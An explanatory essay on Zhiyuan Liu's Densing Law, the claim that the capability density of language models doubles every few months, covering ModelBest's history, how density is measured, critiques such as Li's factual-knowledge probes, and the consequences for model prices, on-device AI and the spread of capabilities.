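# Zhiyuan Liu's argument that efficiency, not raw scale, drives progress toward AGI

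## What does Zhiyuan Liu argue, and how did he come to it?

Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest (面壁智能), a company that grew out of Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory in August 2022. ModelBest makes MiniCPM, a series of small language models that run directly on phones, cars, computers and robots. These on-device models can work with a weak network connection or none, according to *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026), a company profile from the technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西).

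Liu argues that AI advances more through rising efficiency than through growing size. Researchers keep learning to build smaller models that match the scores of earlier, larger ones. He expects this to carry the field toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and to put AGI on everyone's devices. He and his co-authors call the trend the Densing Law. According to Tsinghua University's article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the highest capability density of open models (roughly, how much capability a model has for its size) doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025. Liu's argument opposes the scale-first view, which holds that more compute, data and parameters are the main source of new capability, though he accepts that scale matters.

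### The approach Liu turned from

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. After each batch, the training process shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each token requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two for the prediction and four to calculate the correction, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

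In 2020, for example, OpenAI released GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training a model that large on 300 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²³ operations. Inference, which means running the trained model to get answers, takes about 350 billion operations for each token of an answer. At two bytes per parameter, the model also fills 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a phone has.

Developers accepted such costs because of the scaling law, the finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as parameters and training data grow. One common form is

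L = a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the constants a, b, α and β to experiments. The exponents are small, which makes improvement expensive. If α is 0.3, for instance, halving the first term takes about ten times as many parameters. But a developer could foresee roughly what a larger model would gain, and that made it possible to plan and finance one.

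The fullest account of how Liu's group left this path is *规模之外* ("Beyond Scale", 2026), an article by the business outlet Huxiu on the portal NetEase (网易). According to Huxiu, the results of OpenAI's successive GPT models, not theory, won the industry over. Others followed, with parameter counts climbing into the trillions and training runs growing from thousands of chips to tens of thousands.

### From CPM-1 to MiniCPM

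Liu's laboratory at Tsinghua began by building large models. In 2020 it trained CPM-1, which Huxiu calls China's first large Chinese-language model. Zeng Guoyang, a 22-year-old student of Liu's, led the engineering. The group released the model's parameters, code and training methods, and in 2021 it founded OpenBMB, an open-source community for large models. A 2024 slide deck by ModelBest (面壁智能), *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析*, lists CPM-2, CPM-3, CPM-Ant, CPM-Bee and CPM-Cricket between CPM-1 and the MiniCPM series.

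Liu was already interested in efficiency in 2021, when he, Zeng and their colleagues published a paper on a method called MoEfication. The name comes from "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on any given token. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter takes part in every prediction. The researchers showed that they could convert a trained dense model into a sparse one with the same total number of parameters. The converted model used only 10 to 30 percent of those parameters at a time and kept 95 percent of the original's performance, according to the Huxiu article on 网易. This suggested that a large model relies on a small share of its parameters for much of what it does. The method saves computation but not memory, since all the parameters must still be available, so it would not by itself make a large model run on a phone.

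ModelBest was founded three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with Liu as chief scientist and Zeng as chief technology officer. The question-and-answer site Zhihu led the first investment round in April 2023. Two months later Li Dahai, until then Zhihu's technology chief, took over as ModelBest's chief executive. By that autumn Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu and many smaller Chinese firms were racing to build models with more parameters. ModelBest was competing too, with CPM-Cricket, a general-purpose model of about 100 billion parameters.

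The company changed course at a management meeting around the National Day holiday in early October 2023. A researcher showed curves from his own measurements, which indicated that a model with fewer parameters could reach the same level of ability. The managers gave up CPM-Cricket, on which the company had already spent heavily, and moved its resources to efficiency and on-device models. They formulated the Densing Law afterwards, so they based the decision on one team's early measurements and a hunch that the pattern was general.

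This story depends on the memories of people who attended, and Huxiu published it six days after ModelBest took its first formal step toward a stock listing, so it has probably been tidied in hindsight. The outline is still credible. The MoEfication paper predates the company, and the founders concede the earlier phase in an August 2026 letter to staff, which Zhidongxi printed in full (智东西, *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信*, 2026). They write that they first looked up at the cloud and chased parameter scale like everyone else.

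Huxiu argues that ModelBest's 2023 decision was a choice to pursue efficiency, which then led the company to devices, and the order of events supports this reading. If a given level of ability needs fewer and fewer parameters, models that once required a data centre will eventually fit on a phone. Outsiders have often read the decision instead as a bet on devices and a move away from large models.

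ModelBest's first model after the change of course was MiniCPM-2B, released in February 2024. It had 2 billion parameters, and Huxiu reports that it performed about as well as GPT-3, a model almost 88 times its size. At two bytes per parameter, MiniCPM-2B needs 4 gigabytes of memory and GPT-3 needs 350. The comparison somewhat overstates ModelBest's own contribution, because GPT-3 was nearly four years old by then and much of the gap reflects what the whole field had since learned about training data and methods. This hardly affects Liu's argument, which is about the field's progress.

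### The premises

Liu gives several reasons for putting efficiency first, and they are independent enough that one can fail without the others.

The most general premise is that costs cannot rise without limit. The scaling law supports this, since each further cut in error multiplies the cost. Huxiu reports that by 2025 a frontier training run cost close to a billion dollars and good public text was getting hard to find. Parameter counts and budgets kept rising anyway. There must be a ceiling, but the premise doesn't establish where it is, and a developer who believes it is still far off has no reason to change course yet.

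Liu also told an interviewer that developers will not end up training one model on several million chips, because no single institution could afford it for long. His forecast does not rule out an attempt by a group of companies or a state, or a single company doing it once.

Chinese developers are also short of computing power, so they gain more than their American competitors from any method that gets the same result with less. Recent reporting supports this, more clearly for independent companies than for the largest ones. Li Zhaofeng (李炤锋) interviewed researchers at Chinese model companies in November 2026 for *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量*. He reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips now costs more than 20 million yuan in China, five times the price at the start of the year, and that buyers cannot find a steady supply even at that price (李, 2026). A new American export rule also restricts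 Chinese firms' use of large data centres abroad. Researchers at the biggest companies said they could manage for now, thanks to earlier stockpiles. A researcher at an independent model company described spending half a day to obtain one or two servers for an experiment. He thought his firm could pool all its computing power for one large training run, but if that run failed, its research would fall behind because it could not run a second attempt alongside. ModelBest is also independent, so the premise applies especially to firms like it. The shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to pursue efficiency, but that reason is weaker for a company with ample chips.

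The last premise is that a technology meant for everyone must be cheap to use. In the staff letter on 智东西, Liu and his co-founders argue that AI will reach every household and industry only if people can afford to use it continuously. Phone makers have practical reasons to agree. In *面壁智能启动IPO辅导*, written for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 郑 explains that sending every small request to a data centre costs money, takes time, raises privacy problems and fails where the signal is poor. The premise about cheap use would hold even if chips were plentiful and training budgets were unlimited.

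These reasons reflect Liu's preference, as a researcher, for exploring new directions. In an interview that Huxiu quotes, he asked why everyone must compete on the same road when so much is still unexplored.

### What Liu holds about scale

Liu calls the Densing Law and the scaling law two sides of the same coin. In the formula above, adding parameters and data increases N and D, which lowers the error along a given curve. A better architecture, cleaner data or a better training method changes the constants, which produces a new curve with a lower error at the same size. On Liu's account, higher density means a better scaling curve, and a developer who has one can still move along it by building a bigger model.

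Liu and his co-founders write in their letter that the trend leads "not only" to larger models but also to more efficient ones, which would match or exceed human intelligence in the real world on less than 30 watts, about the power a human brain uses. He does not claim that large models have stopped improving. By density he means general ability in a small space, so he is not recommending small models that do one narrow job. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he told Zhidongxi and other media that a model should acquire general knowledge of the world before training as a specialist, because this raises the level the specialist can reach (网易, *杀进机器人赛道，面壁智能怎么打出差异化*, 2026). His example was Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, whose skill at programming he said rests on a general language model and would not have come from training on code alone.

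The founders also write that computing has already divided into supercomputers, cloud data centres and personal devices. They expect general intelligence to divide the same way, into superintelligence, cloud intelligence and on-device intelligence, with all three existing side by side. They predict that on-device intelligence will be the main arena, because the world's devices together hold more than ten times the computing power of its data centres.

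The analogy supports coexistence better than it supports the ranking. Device computing power is spread across billions of machines, most of them idle for most of the day and many running on batteries, and nobody can easily pool it for one hard problem. The ratio may well show where most everyday AI use could take place, but it gives no reason to expect the most capable systems there, and the founders' own scheme has a separate place for superintelligence. Someone who puts scale first could accept nearly all of the founders' argument and still hold that advances at the frontier depend on the largest machines. The two sides would still disagree about whether scaling or efficiency contributes more to progress, and whether the efficient models could have been developed without the large ones.

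### The company's interest in the argument

Liu's argument is also the business strategy of ModelBest, where he is the third-largest shareholder. He owns 6.79 percent, just ahead of Li Dahai, now also the chairman, with 5.92 percent, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026), a report by China Fund News. The company raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 at a valuation above 20 billion, which makes Liu's stake worth more than 1.3 billion yuan on paper. Its backers include Huawei's investment arm Hubble, China Telecom, a Beijing government fund for AI, and Zhipu, a developer of large models.

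On 11 August 2026 ModelBest registered with the Beijing securities regulator for listing guidance, the stage in which a securities firm prepares a company before it applies to sell shares to the public. A person close to the company told Caixin that it planned to list by the end of the year, and 财新网's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026) adds that it might become the first large-model company to use a standard for unprofitable firms on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology shares. Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026) notes that the registration does not specify a board.

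Many of the figures come from people who gain if investors believe in the efficient route. ModelBest reported more than 38 million total downloads of its MiniCPM models at the end of June 2026 and more than 50 million eight weeks later, but downloads are better evidence of curiosity than of use. Commercial success would not settle the scientific question either. MiniCPM has entered the supply chain for Samsung's flagship phones, and Li Dahai expects outside suppliers to provide 70 percent of on-device AI. But Xiaomi and other phone makers are investing more in their own models. If they succeed, ModelBest could lose its market even if Liu is right about efficiency.

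## How is capability density measured, and how well does the trend hold?

Testing Liu's claim about efficiency first requires a way to measure a model's capability relative to its size. His group published one in December 2024 in *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which Liu co-authored. The paper defines a model's capability density as its effective parameter size divided by its actual parameter count. The effective parameter size is the number of parameters that a fixed family of reference models would need to reach the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

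### From test scores to density

The team's largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters, so most of the method consists of predicting how larger ones, such as a 12-billion-parameter model, would score.

The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 0.005 to 0.8 billion parameters, on the text used to train ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B. They varied the amount of text from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, then fitted the scaling law L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β) to the results, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L measures error on benchmark answers rather than general text, and is higher when a model that has read the question gives the correct answer a lower probability. The answer includes the reasoning that leads to it, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for every test question.

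The next step converts error into a score. The small reference models are little use for this, because most of them do no better than random guessing on the benchmarks. The researchers turned to finished MiniCPM-3 models and their intermediate versions, from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

S is the score, and c, γ, l and d are constants. The curve is flat where the error is high and models only guess, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top score. The researchers fitted it to models below 4 billion parameters and report that it accurately predicted the scores of two much larger models.

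They then run both formulas backwards. A model's score gives an error, and the error gives the size of the reference model that would match it. Since the first formula also contains the amount of training text, they fix that at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

effective size = ((L − bD₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

Dividing by the model's actual parameter count gives its density.

The exponent −1/α magnifies small mistakes. If α is 0.3, underestimating the size-related part of the error by 10 percent makes the effective size 42 percent too large. The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the reference models the team trained. The largest was trained on about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion used in the formula, and a density of 3 for a 9-billion-parameter model implies a reference model more than 30 times larger than any of them. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers who sign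 as Benjamin and Lawrence call the law suspicious, partly because it rests on "tiny in-house models". Mistakes in effective size would distort the growth rate if they grew with effective size, but not if they multiplied every density by the same factor.

### One recipe, one density

The team started from the hypothesis that models of different sizes have the same density if developers make them in the same way and train them fully. Tsinghua University compares this to a manufacturing process. The hypothesis holds for the reference models by definition, because their density is 1 at every size. For any other recipe it could be false, in which case a high density in a small model wouldn't show how good a large model from the same recipe would be.

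The formula shows when the claim would hold. Suppose there is enough training text to make the second term negligible. If a better recipe lowers the constant a to a′, the effective size is (a/a′)^(1/α) × N, and the density is the same for every N. If the recipe raises the exponent from α to α′ instead, the effective size is N^(α′/α), and density increases with size. For instance, if α rises from 0.30 to 0.33, a model 100 times larger than another would have about 1.6 times its density.

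Xiao and colleagues describe progress in the second way: better data, algorithms and architecture raise α. If so, the hypothesis can only be approximate. Their measurements of very large models show the opposite pattern. Llama-3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, was one of the best open models of its time but did not have the highest density. The researchers attribute this to nobody having enough compute and text to train a model of that size fully.

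### The trend and its revisions

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, which have had their main training on text but have not been tuned to follow instructions. They tested knowledge with the MMLU benchmark, logical reasoning with BBH, mathematics with MATH, and programming with HumanEval and MBPP. Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The researchers attribute most of the rise to more and better training text. For example, Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion.

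They then took the highest density reached at each date, ρmax, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

ln(ρmax) = At + B

Here t is the number of days since Llama-1's release. The fit gives A ≈ 0.0073, so the highest density doubles every ln(2)/0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The paper reports an R² of 0.912 in its body and about 0.93 in its opening summary. An R² of 1 would mean that every point lies on the line.

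Several doubling times have been reported. Before the paper appeared, Liu spoke of about eight months. The paper gives both 95 days, or 3.1 months, and 3.3 months. The difference comes from rounding, since rounding A to 0.007 makes the doubling time 99 days. The version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025, which covers 51 models, gives 3.5 months. Xiao and colleagues had warned in a footnote that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, so a small shift with a larger sample is unsurprising. The change from eight months was much larger. Doubling every eight months multiplies density by less than 3 in a year, compared with almost 11 for doubling every 3.5 months.

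The paper's main example compares Mistral-7B, which the French company Mistral released on 27 September 2023, with MiniCPM-2B, which ModelBest released 127 days later, on 1 February 2024. MiniCPM-2B, which the paper counts at 2.4 billion parameters, performed about as well or better with 34 percent as many parameters. If the number of parameters needed for the same performance halved every 95 days, it would have fallen to 40 percent in that time, and if it halved every 3.5 months, to 44 percent. The drop between these two models was therefore somewhat faster than the trend. However, the researchers chose the pair themselves, and MiniCPM-2B is their own model.

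### What the line leaves out

The trend line is fitted only to record-holding models. Records never fall, so they look orderly when plotted against time even if ordinary models scatter widely. A high R² is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for independent points. Records also tend to rise when developers release more models, because more attempts produce more outliers. Benjamin and Lawrence go further and write that the researchers used "statistical tricks to inflate the significance of their result", but they do not list the tricks. They also ask why the law uses parameters instead of compute, since developers may be spending more compute on small models.

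Excluding tuned models is also a limitation, because those are the models people mostly use. Xiao and colleagues left them out because tuning data may resemble the tests, and because the quality of human annotation and the choice of tuning method would blur the comparison. But much recent progress comes from models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and parameter count is a poor measure of their efficiency. A 4-billion-parameter model that writes ten times as many tokens as a 40-billion-parameter model needs about as much arithmetic for its answer. The researchers acknowledge this and propose basing a later version of the law on the computation a model uses to answer.

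*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. Base models scored close to the best tuned models with the same training compute on knowledge tests, but far below them on mathematics and instruction-following. A measure restricted to base models therefore misses little progress in knowledge but a good deal in reasoning.

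### Do the benchmarks measure real gains?

Benchmark scores can rise because developers have prepared their models for the test. Xiao and colleagues concede that developers now include tuning data in the main training of many base models, and that some have over-optimised for benchmarks. They left correcting for these problems to later work.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines the use of knowledge about a test's format and subject when preparing training data, a legitimate practice with a similar effect. At equal training compute, newer models score higher on MMLU than older ones. After the researchers adjusted for this practice, old and new models followed the same curve, as a chart from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows. MMLU is one of the Densing Law's five benchmarks, so the finding casts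 doubt on the idea that training recipes have improved as fast as density has. It doesn't remove the trend altogether, because a newer model of the same size has usually been trained on much more text, which alone would raise its score.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result over more benchmarks. They estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at a given training compute, rather than following records. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models held for later ones. One of the four, BBH, is also in the Densing Law's set. The clear exception was the hardest level of MATH, where attainable scores kept rising.

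The results differ when model size is held constant and compute varies. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52, and larger models still scored higher. Small models have clearly improved, but so unevenly that the choice of benchmarks largely determines the doubling time.

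Zhang and colleagues also looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Models released after the competition did not score significantly higher on it than their results on an older mathematics test would predict (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison cannot detect inflation that affects both tests equally.

Density also becomes unreliable for the best models as they saturate a benchmark. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, a one-point difference in score corresponds to a very large difference in effective size. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the best MMLU scores from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8 percent for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the 89.8 percent estimated for human experts. Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing benchmarks as models master them, but each replacement changes the measure, which makes older and newer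 densities harder to compare.

A simpler measure from 2026 supports the trend's direction but does not confirm its speed. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, doubling every 10.7 months. Doubling a test score differs from doubling effective size, so the 10.7-month figure does not contradict the 3.5-month one.

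### The test on factual knowledge

The most direct challenge to the law came in April 2026 from Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. One of the easiest is to name the capital of Portugal. For harder questions, a model must say when a little-known university opened, or name an obscure computer scientist's field and give one paper, system, institution or co-author as evidence. Li set the tiers using six models of increasing strength, assigning a question to a tier if that tier's model answered it correctly and the next weaker one did not.

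Size predicted the results well. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points (R² = 0.91). Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

If density doubled every 3.5 months, a new model would match the factual knowledge of a model twice its size from 3.5 months earlier. With β₁ at 0.149, doubling the size adds 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.045. The law therefore predicts a gain of about 0.045 every 3.5 months, which is 0.0129 a month or 15 percentage points a year. Li found a gain of 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033). Even at the top of that interval, factual density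 would take about 14 months to double, four times as long as the law predicts.

Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for four common benchmarks:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Gain per month at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
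| MMLU-Pro | Harder subject questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that require more reasoning. SimpleQA fits this pattern, but ten models are too few to be strong evidence.

In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence found that 131 of the 1,400 questions in the first version of Li's study were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that its code did not score models the way the paper described. Correcting both problems cut Li's estimate of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from almost 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before they were posted. He has since removed 89 faulty questions and changed the scoring.

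The trend stayed flat through all of this. In the first version, the monthly change was −0.0010 across 96 models. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis with controls for developer and model family, without the models that set the tiers, and under both scoring methods, and the monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero. Their checks also help address a weakness of the current version, which gives no credit for declining to answer and so penalises newer models if they are more cautious. The first version scored a wrong answer below a refusal, which favours cautious models, and it also showed no gain.

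### Why reasoning may compress where facts do not

Li's explanation comes from information theory. A general procedure can replace many stored answers. A model that has learned to add, for example, does not need to store each sum, and a better training method may teach it a more compact procedure. Arbitrary facts cannot be compressed this way. If a university could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes about 9 bits (2⁹ is 512), and better reasoning does not reduce that. Experiments that Li cites put the storage capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such dates, and only if it stored nothing else.

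Li divides a model's parameters into three shares: one for facts, one for procedures such as reasoning, and one for language. Better recipes can shrink the shares for procedures and language, but not the share for facts. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which small models caught up much faster in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro.

The flat trend may reflect developers' choice of training data rather than a storage limit. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that developers may see little commercial value in training on very obscure facts, and they may have filled their training data with mathematics and code instead. If so, a developer could still raise factual density by repeating rare facts in the training data, up to the limit of a few bits per parameter.

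Li says his result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence, who distrust the law for other reasons, disagree, arguing that its authors never meant it to cover factual recall. They are mostly right, although Xiao and colleagues did include MMLU as a test of knowledge. Li's regression also includes all models, while the law concerns only the best at each date. Liu's team does not appear to have responded to Li publicly.

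Li's paper also gives an example in which density rises more slowly than the law predicts. He writes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, which is a tenfold gain in about three years, or a doubling every 11 months. Doubling every 3.5 months would give a gain of more than 1,200-fold, so a model with under 60 million parameters should now match the 2023 model. Li notes that models with 135 and 270 million parameters score near random on the harder benchmarks. The law fits the best models of a few billion parameters over about two years, but the number of parameters needed for a fixed level of ability cannot keep halving indefinitely.

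## What does Liu conclude about cost, devices, the spread of capability and forecasts?

Liu reasons that if the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every 3.5 months, the arithmetic and memory needed to run a model with that ability roughly halve too. He concludes that AI will keep getting cheaper, move onto personal devices, and become usable by almost everyone. He also treats the trend as a planning tool and expects AI to speed it up.

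### Cost

At the Densing Law's rate, the cost of a given level of ability should fall about 11-fold a year. Xiao and colleagues compare their law with the prices of models at least as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022. By August 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.075, about 1/267 as much. They estimate that the price halved roughly every 2.6 months, faster than density grew.

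Over those 20 months, density doubling every 3.5 months would have cut the cost by a factor of about 52, which leaves a factor of 5 to explain. Xiao and colleagues point to better serving software, which moves data through memory faster and skips calculations that barely affect the answer. Competition also lowered prices. The American investment firm a16z notes that rival low-cost companies can all host the same open model, which reduces profit margins. The example also overstates the fall, because $0.075 was Google's price for reading a prompt. Google charged $0.30 per million tokens for writing an answer, which is 67 times less than GPT-3.5's flat rate and much closer to the factor of 52 expected from density alone.

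Other price data vary widely. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), cites a study of the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests, including the cost of all the reasoning a model writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, by Du (2026), tracks prices within classes of model, such as economy and mid-tier.

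| Estimate | Price of | Fall per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-3.5's level of ability | 25-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, slowest case | A fixed benchmark score | 9-fold | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI, science questions | GPT-4's score on PhD-level questions | 40-fold | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, fastest case | A fixed benchmark score | 900-fold | 1.2 |
| Study cited by Gundlach and colleagues | A correct answer on MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 2.6 |
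| Study cited by Gundlach and colleagues | A correct answer on AIME 2024 | 3.2-fold | 7.1 |
| Du | An economy model | 1.9-fold | 13 |
| Du | A mid-tier model | 1.6-fold | 19 |

Most estimates for a fixed level of ability are near Liu's rate or above it, so this is his best-supported conclusion. Du's figures are much lower, probably because the models in each class improve as they get cheaper. A customer who always buys the current economy model pays half as much after about 13 months and gets a better model. Customers who always buy the best model may save nothing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from more expensive models.

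Prices may not keep falling this fast. The fastest declines Epoch AI found came in the last year of its data, which ends in March 2025, and the group doubts they will persist. Some ways of saving also reach a limit. For instance, developers can store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, but cannot repeat that step many times. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which would tend to hold prices up even as efficiency improves.

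Because models quickly get cheaper, developers have only a short time to earn money from each one. Xiao and colleagues expect an equally good and cheaper rival about three months after any release, and Liu has warned that a developer has three to six months to recover a model's cost. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a model sells the same number of tokens every month, and its developer must match the price of equally good rivals, which halves every 3.5 months. The model's lifetime income is then only 3.5/ln(2) ≈ 5 times what it would earn in one month at the launch price, and half of that arrives in the first 3.5 months. Real developers do better when sales grow or customers are slow to switch, but the calculation still shows why Xiao and colleagues advise against spending heavily on a very large model for a small gain in performance.

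### Devices

Chips are improving too. Xiao and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 2.1 years, or 767 days. Density doubles about every 99 days, and the two growth rates add (1/99 + 1/767 ≈ 1/88), so the effective size of the largest model that a chip of a given price can run doubles about every 88 days. Using the later density figure of 3.5 months gives about 93 days. Better chips supply only about a ninth of this growth, so the estimate depends mostly on the Densing Law.

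Liu has forecast that the chips in phones, PCs or cars will run models with the abilities of Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. Google has not published the model's size. If matching it took 1 trillion parameters at first, doing so with 4 billion would require halving the parameter count about eight times. At Liu's rate, that would take 28 months, so a phone could match Gemini 3 in early 2028. At one halving every 11 months, the rate that Li's MMLU example implies, it would take more than seven years. The phone model would also be able to answer far fewer factual questions unless it could look up the answers.

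In its latest measurement of models on consumer hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI adds that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. In *The Desktop Frontier*, the practitioner Osman (2026) forecast slower progress, with models on such a card taking roughly 18 months to match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models at the time.

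Phones have less memory than the 32 gigabytes on a gaming card, so the models they can run lag further behind. Epoch AI's data include one model of about the right size for a phone, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025. It scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it scored 52, close to Claude 2.1 from November 2023. It was therefore about nine months behind on GPQA Diamond and 21 months behind on MMLU-Pro, which fits Li's finding that reasoning compresses better than facts.

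Many everyday requests do not need a frontier model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared local models with frontier models on single chat and reasoning questions. The local models did at least as well 23 percent of the time in 2023 and 71 percent in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period, doubling about every 10 months. This is progress toward the founders' goal of human-level intelligence on less than 30 watts, though at about a third of the rate the Densing Law describes.

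In July 2026 ModelBest released two robot models that run on the device itself, according to Zhidongxi. One lets a robot dog follow a person using only its own camera and processor, with no network, and responds in about 180 milliseconds. The other has 1.5 billion parameters, performs about as well as models of 3 to 4 billion, and retains the last minute of what it has seen. It processes frames as they arrive, which takes 3.3 trillion operations, compared with 125 trillion to recalculate 60 past frames for every decision. A measure based on parameters would not capture this saving, because it comes from the way the model runs.

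No AI device has replaced the phone so far, and unfinished technology may be part of the reason. Liu told Zhidongxi that language models are mature enough for developers to concentrate on density, but that models which see and hear still lack a few pieces. He said models that act in the physical world are still exploratory and have not had their "ChatGPT moment". A new kind of device would probably need all of these abilities to work together.

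Hardware has meanwhile become more expensive. Data centres are buying so much memory that phone makers are short of it. The market research firm IDC reports in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* that shipments fell to 255 million in the third quarter of 2026. In December it forecast that phone makers would ship 953 million phones in 2027, the first total below a billion since 2012. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that IDC expects the average price to rise 16.5 percent in 2027 to $682. After a rise of 28.7 percent in 2026, the average phone would then cost about 50 percent more than in 2025. The technology site 快科技 reports in *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) that supply contracts and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, and that IDC does not expect the shortage to ease before the second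 half of 2028.

The 88-day estimate doesn't account for this problem because it is based on computing power, not memory. The shortage makes smaller models more valuable, but it also removes many of the phones that could run them. IDC expects sales of low-priced phones to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Some of the price increase reflects this shift toward expensive phones, but people with little money will still have fewer phones to choose from.

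### The spread of capability

Liu expects falling costs to bring AI to everyone. In their staff letter, the founders imagine an assistant in every physical device that perceives and decides continuously without sending data off the device. A car would keep making decisions in a tunnel with no signal, and each plant in a field would have its own agent to decide when to water it. Open models matter to this vision because anyone can download them. Xiao and colleagues also credit open models with speeding up progress by letting researchers with modest equipment contribute, and urge developers to publish their best methods.

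Open models have stayed close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. This measure includes models far too large for a phone, so it shows how soon companies and laboratories gain access to an ability, and ordinary users who run models on personal devices wait longer.

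The same process spreads dangerous abilities. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, who study AI governance, argued in 2023 that as training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to build a model with any given ability, including people who would misuse it. The biggest investors benefit from the same improvements and usually reach each new ability first. This leaves some time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available, and the researchers argue that governments should use this time to prepare defences.

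In hacking, that time is already short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in October 2026. That model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each. If that cost fell 11-fold a year, an attack would cost about $90 after one year. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but they gain little if users receive the fixes too late.

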